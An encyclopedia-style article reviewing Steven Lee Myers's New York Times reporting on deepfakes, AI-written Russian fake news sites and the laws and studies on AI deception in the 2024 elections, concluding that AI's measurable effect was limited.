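# Steven Lee Myers on deepfakes and generative AI in the 2024 elections

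## The warnings before the 2024 votes and the rules that followed

Steven Lee Myers reports on misinformation and disinformation for The New York Times. In 2023 he and his colleagues began to cover the fear among many researchers, officials and political consultants that fake audio, images and video made with artificial intelligence would disrupt the 2024 elections in the United States, India, the European Union and dozens of other places. They then covered the campaigns, and in June 2025 Myers and a co-author judged that AI had begun to affect results. Other observers of the same elections concluded that AI deception had mattered little.

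Before covering misinformation, Myers spent seven years reporting from Russia and two as bureau chief in Baghdad, according to *Steven Lee Myers*, a Penguin Random House author profile. He also wrote *The New Tsar* (2015), a biography of Vladimir Putin. He had just finished as Beijing bureau chief when the Times moved him to the misinformation beat in 2022, according to a staff memo printed by Talking Biz News. He works from San Francisco, according to the writers' organisation PEN America, which interviewed him after the 2024 vote.

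Several terms need defining because reporters and legislators use them loosely. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a written request. A deepfake is audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person's voice to imitate it with AI. A cheap fake misleads without AI, through ordinary editing, a false caption or removal from context. A staged video shows people performing a fabricated scene, and may or may not be altered with AI afterwards. Misinformation is any falsehood, whatever the intent, and disinformation is falsehood that someone spreads in order to deceive. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort, often by a state, to sway opinion in another country.

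### Three articles

In March 2023 some people mistook a generated image of Pope Francis in a puffy designer jacket for a photograph. Others believed images of an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest that had never happened. Both came from Midjourney, a popular image generator, and both appear in *Can we no longer believe anything we see?* (2023), which Myers wrote for The New York Times with Tiffany Hsu, a colleague on the disinformation team. Myers and Hsu themselves wrote that anyone could now make a lifelike picture by typing a description, and that such advances were "already fueling disinformation".

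The people Hsu and Myers quoted made the darker forecasts. Wasim Khaled, chief executive of Blackbird.AI, a company that helps clients fight disinformation, expected a day when "nothing you see on the internet can be believed". Jeff McGregor of Truepic, which verifies digital content, thought the problem would grow so fast that the public would have to learn quickly. Both companies were in the business of countering the threat the men described. Mickey Osterreicher, general counsel for the National Press Photographers Association, said social media users were already ignoring labels that identified images as artificial and choosing to believe they were photographs. More reassuringly, Hsu and Myers reported that news organisations could still spot generated images fairly easily, "at least for now", from signs such as spectacles that melted into a cheek.

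Hsu and Myers turned to elections in June with *A.I.'s Use in Elections Sets Off a Scramble for Guardrails*. In a passage that Political Wire reprinted in *AI in Elections Sets Off a Scramble for Guardrails* (2023), they reported that a "slow drip" of AI-composed fund-raising emails and promotional images had become "a steady stream" of campaign material. They stated as fact that this was rewriting the political playbook for democratic elections around the world, a large claim given how few cases there were at the time. They attributed the call for legislation to consultants, election researchers and lawmakers. Larry Huynh, incoming president of the American Association of Political Consultants, expected people to be tempted to push the limits. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, worried about voters who stop trusting their eyes and ears and give up on finding out what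 is true.

The broadest of the three, *Elections and Disinformation Are Colliding Like Never Before in 2024* (Hsu and Myers, 2024), written with Stuart A. Thompson, appeared on 9 January 2024. It described several pressures at once: baseless claims of election fraud, foreign influence operations, AI, and social media companies that had scaled back their safeguards and election teams. The reporters wrote in their own voice that AI "has supercharged disinformation efforts and distorted perceptions of reality". Their evidence was weaker than the word "supercharged" implies. It included fake images that promoted a conspiracy theory about a plot to replace white Europeans, and a Russian operation, Doppelgänger, that "appeared to have used" AI tools to create fake news outlets about American politics.

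Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the situation a "perfect storm of disinformation", but said almost every democracy was under stress "independent of technology". Katie Harbath, who had managed elections policy at Facebook, predicted that by 2025 "the world is going to look very different", referring to political upheaval in general, with AI only part of it. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, warned specifically that AI could imitate material from election offices on a large scale or manufacture a damaging late surprise. The reporters also mentioned a possible benefit, citing a report from the University of Chicago and Stanford University on chatbots that could inform voters.

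### What was known and what was forecast

Taken together, the articles give four reasons why AI seemed likely to help make 2024 an unusually bad year for deception. Convincing fakes had become cheap, detection lagged behind, the platforms had cut their safeguards, and about half the world's people lived where major elections were due.

The first premise was already true of still images and voices in 2023. For video it was a forecast, since Hsu and Myers wrote in April only that generative AI "could" make fake videos easier to produce. In one article, they described alarm that tools for deception were advancing far faster than tools for detecting it, but also said that attentive newsrooms could catch most generated images. The lag in detection was therefore more of a problem for ordinary users scrolling a feed than for professionals.

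YouTube had reversed its policy on false claims about the 2020 election in 2023, as part of the platforms' retreat. Researchers were pulling back too, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Alex Stamos, former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had tracked election falsehoods, said a congressional investigation had cost the university nearly $1 million in legal fees and discouraged a study of the 2024 elections.

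The January article said billions of people would vote in 2024, "around half of the global population, by some estimates". That estimate, usually cited without enough care, makes sense only as a count of everyone living in the countries holding elections, including children and non-voters. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (2024) projected that two billion people would vote in more than 50 countries, which is a record but closer to a quarter of the world's population.

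Even if all four premises are accepted, the argument also requires that deceivers prefer AI to older methods, that their fakes reach many voters, and that those voters believe them and act differently. In January 2024 these were still predictions, and researchers later found that few deceptive deepfakes spread widely that year. The nearest thing to a precedent was in Slovakia, where an audio recording surfaced days before the 2023 election. In it, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party appeared to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. The party lost, but the Munich Security Conference later judged the recording's role in the defeat uncertain.

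### Early campaign cases

Much of the campaign material that caused alarm in 2023 was openly AI-generated, or at least easy to identify as such. Anthony Furey, a former newspaper columnist running for mayor of Toronto, published a 42-page platform in which one picture showed a person with three arms. His campaign confirmed that it had used AI images, and an adviser said the arm "wasn't intentional", according to CTV News' *Three-armed person mistakenly exposes AI-generated images in Toronto mayoral platform*. The Decoder reported that the campaign then replaced the picture with a less conspicuous AI-generated one. Another image showed people camping on a Toronto street, a problem Furey promised to remove. Campaigns have long used stock photographs, but this image also implied something about conditions in a named city.

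The New Zealand National Party did something similar on Instagram. Vice described the party's advertisements as showing thieves ransacking a store, smiling nurses and a woman looking fearfully out of a window. *Artificial intelligence and elections*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, records that the party confirmed the images were AI-made and that a spokesperson defended them as innovative. The images were not deepfakes in the strict sense, since they did not fabricate the words or actions of a real person.

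In the United States, the Republican National Committee released a film within hours of President Biden announcing that he would run again. Fortune (2024) recounted that the film depicted an imagined second Biden term, with scenes that included a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A caption read "Built entirely with AI imagery", so the film could hardly be called a forgery, though a viewer could object to it as scaremongering.

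On the eve of the first round of Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, a Twitter account posing as a local news outlet posted fake audio of the candidate Paul Vallas, in which a clone of his voice seemed to condone killings by police. Vallas's campaign denounced it, and the account soon disappeared. Vallas finished first in that round and lost the April run-off, but nobody has shown that the recording affected either result.

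An AI-generated image that is openly disclosed can later deceive people even if no one alters it. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, marked his Midjourney pictures of Donald Trump's arrest as creations when he posted them. Hsu and Myers described another generated image, of Trump marching before a crowd, that lost its disclosure as soon as someone reshared it on Twitter. The labels that some legislators later chose as their remedy can be lost in the same way.

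### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters began to receive automated calls in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice used his favourite word, "malarkey", and told Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they could not vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Up to 25,000 people received the call, according to the Munich Security Conference.

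Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the recording with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. He said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Steve Kramer, a political operative who had worked for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary, paid him $150 for the job. According to News21, a student reporting project, Phillips denied any knowledge of the scheme and denounced Kramer. Kramer admitted to commissioning the calls. He said he had spent about $500 in total and had wanted to alert the country to the danger and provoke regulation.

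The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, chiefly over the false caller ID. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, had agreed to pay $1 million the month before. The League of Women Voters sued to bar Kramer and the businesses he had used from deceptive communications in later elections. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His defence argued that the primary, which the national party had refused to sanction, was not a real election, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count.

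The case settled the argument about cost, since one person with a laptop had imitated a sitting president for less than the price of a newspaper advertisement. The call also came when a correction would be hardest to spread. The case proves much less about the effect on voters. Reporters exposed the call almost at once, and Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes. No one established how many voters, if any, stayed at home. The perpetrator, if his account is true, was staging a demonstration of the danger the articles had described.

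### Federal and state rules

Within three weeks, on 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use one in a robocall. The ruling took effect immediately and gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for pursuing offenders. It covered only telephone calls, so it would not have applied to the Vallas recording, which circulated on Twitter.

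Congress and federal agencies failed in their wider attempts to restrict AI in federal election communications, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted. In May 2023, Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced bills that would have made campaigns disclose their use of AI. The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules in September 2024, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology. Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, still described an absence of federal rules in September 2026 in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

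That left regulation to the states. California and Texas had passed the first election-deepfake laws in 2019, and by October 2024 at least 19 states had laws on AI in elections, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). The latest count is 31, which NCSL reached in June 2026. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) gave the same figure on 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. The count includes some states whose laws the courts have since blocked.

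Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, says in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep* (2026) that 28 states require disclosure of political deepfakes, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a warning attached. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states with bans. Many of the laws apply only in the 90 days before an election, and the Texas law applies only in the last 30.

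The laws Louisiana and Maryland passed in 2026 show how much the two approaches differ. Louisiana allows a campaign to air a fabricated confession by a state or local candidate if the advertisement carries a clear AI warning, and its law does not protect candidates for federal office. In Maryland a label is not a defence, but a prosecutor must show that the accused acted knowingly or recklessly, intended something such as influencing a voting decision, and caused or meant to cause harm, which the statute does not define. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

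It is doubtful that labels work. Langehennig cites two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts' claims, but a plain "AI-generated" label barely changed their willingness to share the posts. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI in the 2026 cycle, and about seven in ten carried no disclosure. Not all of those were deceptive, and the count does not show how many broke a law.

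### The courts

California passed the most ambitious law, AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. It banned "materially deceptive" audio and visual media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment if the media was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or confidence in the result. Anyone who received such material could sue. Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies as "Mr Reagan" and had made a mock advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law immediately. Judge John A. Mendez blocked most of it on 2 October 2024, so those provisions were in force for only about two weeks of the presidential campaign.

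Mendez struck down California's AB 2839 for good on 29 August 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that the state has a compelling interest in acting. The examples before him included the New Hampshire robocall. But he treated the law as viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate and not those that helped one. It also went beyond defamation and fraud, because it required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and let almost anyone sue. California had not shown that less restrictive options, including existing defamation law, fact-checking and public education, were inadequate.

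Mendez suggested a narrower statute, such as one limited to demonstrable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting. That law might well have covered the New Hampshire call, but it would not have covered the Vallas recording, so Vallas would have had to rely on defamation law.

Mendez had already rejected a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, as the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) reported. Neither ruling covered a third California law of 2024, AB 2355, which requires disclosure in political committees' AI-made advertisements. The *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours such laws, also lists Hawaii's law as struck down.

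Labeling requirements face the same objection. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters sided with a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's law, which required only disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). If other judges follow her, the disclosure laws in 28 states will be vulnerable to legal challenge, as well as the three state bans.

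Powers Gardner and Cleland object to this approach on practical grounds. They argue that a liar could evade a narrow definition of AI by switching to another tool, while a broad definition would cover ordinary photo editing. They would instead punish specific kinds of election deception whatever the method, which has the advantage of covering cheap fakes.

### Companies and campaigns

Meta had already run into that difficulty with its own rules. Its policy on manipulated media covered only video altered with AI to show people saying things they had not said. In February 2024 Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, considered a misleadingly edited clip of Biden that had stayed up because its maker had not used AI. According to Michigan Public (2024), Michael McConnell, the board's co-chair, said the policy "makes little sense" and thought the omission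 of fake audio was perhaps its most worrying gap. That spring, Meta announced that it would label a wider range of AI-made content.

The AI companies also set their own limits. OpenAI barred the use of its tools for impersonating candidates and for political campaigning, and Midjourney stopped users from generating images of Biden and Trump. Google and Meta required advertisers to disclose AI alterations in political ads. In February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to help detect and counter deceptive AI election content. These promises were voluntary, and Just Security criticised such policies as vague, overly broad and hard to enforce.

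A paper from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy had urged parties and campaigns to pledge publicly not to use deceptive AI content. The presidential campaigns mostly described how they used AI internally instead. Trump's campaign said in May 2024 that it used "proprietary algorithmic tools" to deliver emails efficiently and keep false information off its sign-up lists. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, added that it did not "engage or utilize" tools supplied by an AI company. The Biden-Harris campaign allowed generative AI only for productivity work such as data analysis and coding, and its lawyers were preparing to fight deepfakes of the president in court.

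Cheung's statement did not limit what Trump himself could post. In August 2024 Trump shared AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift's fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts and wrote "I accept!", though Swift had not endorsed anyone.

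## Russian fake news sites and staged videos in the 2024 US campaign

In May 2024 Myers published an investigation of John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Palm Beach County, Florida, who had fled to Moscow in 2016 and faced charges of extortion and wiretapping at home. In the article, which the public radio station WLRN reprinted as *Once a sheriff's deputy in Florida, now a source of disinformation*, Myers described more than 160 websites that posed as news outlets in the United States, Britain and France. Russia needed a large number of paid trolls to reach American voters in 2016, but officials and researchers told Myers that Dougan might be doing much the same job "largely by himself" with commercially available AI tools.

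### How the network worked

To set up each site, the operator registered a domain with a plausible name, such as The Boston Times or Chicago Chronicle, and added a ready-made publishing template and invented journalists. In *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, Sadeghi (2024) traced the portrait of one supposed environmental journalist, Lucas Turner, to a male model in Spain who had not agreed to its use. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources.

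The operator then filled the sites with articles that AI tools had rewritten from Fox News, Russian state media and other outlets, usually with a political slant, and was careless about hiding it. Sadeghi found sections still titled "Fox Politics Rewritten" and "Russian Publications Rewritten", and one article that ended with an instruction to take a conservative line against the French government. Pangram Labs, an AI detection company, estimated that the network had published more than 50,000 articles in under a year. Dougan had explained online in 2016 that genuine news and pictures on the front page help disguise an invented story.

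The sites mixed a small number of invented stories in with the filler. Western officials attributed these stories to Russian intelligence agencies or to Putin's administration. A typical one started as a video on an obscure channel, in which a supposed whistleblower described some outrage. One of the sites reported the video as news, and pro-Kremlin accounts and Russian state media then cited the site. Researchers at Clemson University call this "narrative laundering", because each step hides where the story came from. One invented story was that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought two yachts, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene repeated it on X.

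When a site attracted too much attention, another replaced it. The Chicago Chronicle site lasted about two weeks. Sadeghi linked the network to 132 new domains registered in a single week in May 2024.

### Reach and responsibility

NewsGuard counted 7,934 references to the sites in news articles and social media posts between September 2023 and May 2024. Myers wrote that more than 37 million people had seen the network's output, in 16 languages, but Sadeghi had counted 37.7 million views. That is a weaker measure, because one person can account for many views and a view records only that something appeared on a screen. The total covered 19 false stories in 122,785 articles and posts, which averaged about 300 views each, though a few drew far more. A false story that Zelensky had bought King Charles's country house drew 1.3 million views in six days. NewsGuard did not separate American readers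 from the rest. Because it was following the invented stories, its figures give very little indication of whether anyone read the AI-written filler.

Dougan denied operating the sites. He told the Times that he lived on sales of security devices he had designed and took no money from the Russian authorities. Myers countered the denial with a trail of shared domains and IP addresses and an account from Jose Lambiet, a friend of 20 years, who said Dougan had told him in January that he had created the sites. Neither Myers nor Sadeghi had proof of who was paying.

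The Washington Post (2024) found that proof in October, in more than 150 documents obtained by a European intelligence service. According to the documents, Dougan received payments from an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and subsidies and direction from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin. Some payments came after the sites began having trouble using Western AI systems that spring, when Dougan wanted a server that could generate its own content. Dougan said the documents must be fabrications. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* repeated the main points when the department imposed sanctions on the institute after the election.

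The denials became much harder to believe in November 2026, when hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026) reported in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the files confirmed the institute's funding. They also showed that an associate who, according to earlier reports, belonged to the GRU had regularly sent proof of payment for the fake sites in 2022 and 2023. Lyndell (2026) concluded from the same files in *Johnny on the spot* that Russian intelligence services had coordinated many of Dougan's activities, and that he had earned almost nothing from them. Dougan had a sponsor and a handler, and his sites carried videos from a larger operation, so it is wrong to describe him as one man replacing a troll farm.

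Microsoft named that operation Storm-1516. Clemson researchers had identified it in 2023, and in *Writers of the Storm*, Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024) tied it closely to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also created the troll farm of 2016. Accounts of who leads Storm-1516 still differ. The Clemson team stresses the foundation, while Hock presents Dougan as the architect. Defense One (2024), citing the Clemson findings, reported that the groups spreading Storm-1516's stories shifted in 2024 from attacking Ukraine's government to attacking the Democratic presidential nominee.

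### The fabrications of the autumn

Just after the vote, The New York Times' *How Russia Openly Escalated Its Election Interference Efforts* (2024) described a late wave of fabricated videos and a Kremlin that no longer hid its role in them. The article continues Myers's reporting on Dougan, but the copy in a public database of AI incidents has no byline, so his authorship is unconfirmed. As far as anyone has shown, most of the videos it described used little or no AI.

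The best known of the staged videos showed a pair of hands opening postal ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up the ones for Trump. County officials quickly pointed out that the envelopes and ballots were not the kind they used. NHPR's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* (2024) reported that Darren Linvill of Clemson had traced the clip to Storm-1516, partly through the account that posted it. Neither Linvill nor the federal agencies that blamed Russia suggested that the video's makers had used AI.

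The same goes for a clip in which a man claiming to be a newly arrived Haitian immigrant said he had voted for Kamala Harris in one Georgia county and was on his way to vote in another. Linvill told Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024) that the style and production value immediately made him suspicious. In a third video, Mira Terada, the head of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, appeared as herself and interviewed a "whistle-blower" about fraud in Arizona.

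AI was probably involved in the accusations against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* counted at least four false claims that Walz had assaulted students when he was a teacher, and Linvill connected at least two of them to Storm-1516. In the first, Dougan appeared on a podcast with an anonymous man who posed as a former exchange student from Kazakhstan. The Times called that interview staged. A video of another supposed student appeared eleven days later, and NewsGuard told The Washington Post that this accuser was probably an AI-generated persona. According to Microsoft, a fake video smearing Walz drew nearly 5 million views on X in less than a day. The Treasury later said the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had "manipulated" a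 video about a vice-presidential candidate, but didn't name the candidate or the method.

The last fakes were forged official statements. One video claimed that the CIA had identified votes cast in the names of dead Americans. Another carried a false FBI warning of a terrorist threat that told people to vote "remotely", and a third showed a fake FBI statement about prison officials rigging inmates' votes. Both agencies disowned them. Officials attributed the CIA video to Russia, and industry experts linked it to a different group, which had spread falsehoods about the Paris Olympics. The New York Times did not report how the forgers made any of the three videos. They would have needed only a logo, a caption and a recorded voice, but they may have used AI.

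Earlier in the campaign, Storm-1516 had pushed a video in which a woman accused Harris of injuring her in a 2011 hit-and-run. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, judged in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russian actors had staged the video. It listed the video, along with altered videos of Harris's speeches, as the work of people who used simpler methods or used AI only to enhance their material.

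The clearest deepfakes from Dougan's circle were audio. A clip in August purported to capture Barack Obama implying that Democrats had ordered the attempt on Trump's life, and The Washington Post ranked it among the most viral Russian disinformation aimed at Harris. An earlier recording imitated two American officials, Victoria Nuland and James O'Brien, discussing who should succeed the dead Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Detection lagged behind in this case, as people had feared in 2023. Sadeghi ran the recording through several detection tools, which rated it unlikely to be AI-generated, but Hafiz Malik, a forensics specialist at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, concluded that it was a fake whose makers had probably processed the sound to defeat such tools.

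The Times reported that any influence on the outcome "remains uncertain". A week after the vote, Michigan Public's *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024) reported no sign so far that foreign efforts had swayed results. Dougan wrote to the Times that "the damage is done" when many of the sites went offline on the eve of the election, though he still denied that they were his.

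### China and Iran

Myers also covered China and Iran, the other two governments that US officials accused of meddling. In October, Frenkel, Hsu and Myers (2024) wrote in *How Russia, China and Iran are interfering in the presidential election* that advances in AI had let state agents work "with more finesse and efficiency" than in earlier elections. They cited OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than 20 operations from Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere, which had used its products to fill websites, spread propaganda on social media and write replies to particular posts.

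The article's most striking Chinese example was a deepfake video of a Republican congressman from Virginia, aimed at Taiwan. The Chinese caption falsely claimed that he was soliciting votes for a Taiwanese presidential candidate critical of Beijing, who went on to win. According to ODNI, pro-China accounts also used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to stir up American arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but China was not using AI to try to change the outcome of the US election.

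Iranian operatives used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. Frenkel and her colleagues described Iranian sites aimed at narrow audiences, including one for Arab Americans in suburban Detroit and one for military veterans. Iran's most intrusive operation was a conventional hack, in which it stole and leaked emails from Trump's advisers.

### What AI added

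DC Weekly, the oldest site in Dougan's network, allows an unusually direct test of AI's effect because it ran for months without AI and then adopted it almost overnight. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly every article on the site before the operation became public and, in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories from partisan and Russian outlets almost word for word. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere. One story on the first day contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The operators also used the model to score source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

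Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the site switched to AI. The researchers compared it with the busier part of the period before AI, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the gain.

To measure variety, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts text into 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article: H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that the model assigns to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and a wider mix of topics scores higher. The average rose by about 55 percent, from 0.29 to 0.45, which they describe as almost double. Because the measure covers the mix of topics within individual articles, it is only an indirect guide to the range of the site. A separate comparison of June with October found much more about guns and crime, even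 after allowing for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, but the researchers could not tell whether the operators had intended that shift.

Finally, the team tested how persuasive the articles were. They randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and recruited a balanced sample of American adults, keeping 880 in the analysis. After reading, participants rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and credibility ratings were nearly the same.

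AI let the operators more than double their output without a measurable loss of quality, but it did not make the propaganda more convincing. The study had no comparison site, and Wack and colleagues concede that other changes may have coincided with the switch to AI. The participants in their experiment had also agreed to read the articles, while a fake newspaper with few visitors has no such guaranteed audience. Myers's chronology suggests that the laundering method did not depend on AI, since DC Weekly began publishing the elaborate fabrications in August 2023, some weeks before it adopted the new tools. The method's first viral successes came after that.

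The intelligence agencies had reached a similar view during the campaign. In September 2024 ODNI reported that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. It said Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though not all of it had spread. ODNI thought the danger would depend on whether foreign actors could get round the restrictions in commercial tools without being caught, build sophisticated models of their own, and deliver the content to the right audience.

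Dougan's new server addressed the first problem. Sadeghi told The Washington Post that it had led to an explosion of output, and that the network's total views had grown from 37.7 million in May to 64 million by October. These cumulative totals imply that average monthly views rose from a little over 4 million to somewhat more than 5 million during the busiest part of a presidential campaign, so output evidently grew much faster than the audience.

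Linvill told Michigan Public that Storm-1516 had come to rely on real users to spread its videos, whereas the trolls of 2016 had used bots and fake accounts. To reach an audience, the Russian state broadcaster RT and Russia's domestic security service channelled at least $10 million to prominent American political influencers, according to the Justice Department. The influencers said they had not known where the money came from.

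## The case that AI deception had little effect in 2024

In May 2024, the month of Myers's investigation into Dougan, The New York Times ran an article headlined "A.I. Promised to Upend the 2024 Campaign. It Hasn't Yet." In *Apocalypse later*, Jackson and Conroy (2024) took the headline as a sign that large news outlets were already lowering expectations. The article probably appeared in print on 28 May as The New York Times' *A.I.'s Effect on Election Is Still Mostly Theoretical* (2024), in which an adviser called AI "the dog that didn't bark". A library catalogue entry for the print version lists no author, so whether Myers contributed is unconfirmed.

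AI tools also disappointed campaigns. More than 30 technology companies pitched such tools to them that year, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024). Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, used one from Civox to call almost 1,000 voters in five minutes, and nearly all of them hung up within seconds. Diemer wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but someone who was would have had the same trouble keeping voters on the line.

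After the vote, fact-checkers and reporters mostly agreed that the expected wave of AI deception had not happened. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found many viral false claims about vote counting, postal ballots and voting machines, but most were in ordinary text posts or in pictures and video taken out of context. Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School told Tuquero that AI had not driven either of the two big false stories of the final weeks, about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio and about federal hurricane relief. AI images of the pets spread widely online, but only after Trump and his running mate had made the claim. Shannon Bond of NPR reached a similar conclusion in Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, reporting that in many countries the most visible AI content was memes that nobody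 tried to pass off as real.

### Seventy-eight cases

For firmer evidence, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in the magazine WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they judged whether each maker had meant to deceive and estimated what the deceptive content would have cost to make without AI. They had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were also checking their own forecast.

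Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases they reviewed. Four of the other cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and without those the count is 39 of 74. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve their material in 19 of them. One California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to read out his typed messages at meetings with voters.

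Some of these judgments are debatable. The table of cases posted at Princeton University lists a video that falsely showed the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister as campaigning without deceptive intent. It also lists several cases of chatbots giving voters wrong information as non-deceptive, which is reasonable because nobody intended the error, but those voters were still misinformed. Pornographic deepfakes of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are listed as non-deceptive too, though they can do harm even if no one believes them. Many of the 78 cases are not deepfakes in the strict sense.

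Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the 39 deceptive cases would have cost to make without AI, and put none above a few hundred dollars. One case was the fake audio of Barack Obama that Dougan's circle spread after the attempt on Trump's life. Kapoor and Narayanan classed its purpose as sowing discord, chose a voice actor as the alternative to AI, and found one advertising a rate of $250 for an hour, which they used as their whole estimate for the clip. For the New Hampshire robocall, they priced a Biden impersonator at $200 an hour, compared with the $1 that the cloned voice had cost. That saving is large as a proportion but trivial to anyone who can pay for thousands of calls.

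This ignores the need to find an actor who sounds enough like Obama, agrees to the job and keeps quiet about it afterwards. Pricing one item at a time also suits a single recording much better than a stream of text. For an Iranian operation that produced AI-written articles, Kapoor and Narayanan suggested an editor at $9 to $24 a page, or synonym-generating software at $99 a year. At the editor's lowest rate, and assuming a page each, the 50,000 or more articles on Dougan's sites would have cost at least $450,000. AI therefore made bulk text significantly cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that production was never the main obstacle, because AI does not reduce the cost of distribution. The figures for Dougan's network support this, since its output grew much faster than its audience.

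Most of the deception did not involve AI. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected viral falsehoods about the presidential race on a public dashboard. The dashboard had about 700 examples when the project examined the role of AI for *Track the trends*. Kapoor and Narayanan report the project's finding that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. The project put AI's share at about 6 percent of examples, so cheap fakes would make up roughly two-fifths. Plain false claims and other tactics presumably made up the rest.

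The comparison counts examples, not how many people saw each one. It may also miss some AI content, because a fact-checker can expose a miscaptioned photograph by finding the original, but a wholly generated picture or recording has no original to find. Even so, undetected AI fakes would have to be very numerous to close a sevenfold gap, and fact-checkers elsewhere found gaps at least as wide. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

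### Persuasion, reach and demand

Simon and Altay (2025) made the fullest theoretical case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also for the Knight Institute. Felix Simon had been sceptical in print since 2023, before the 2024 results could have shaped his view. For AI-made falsehoods to swing an election, people have to see them, they have to change what people do, and they have to add something to the falsehoods already circulating. Simon and Altay think each condition is harder to meet than the warnings assumed.

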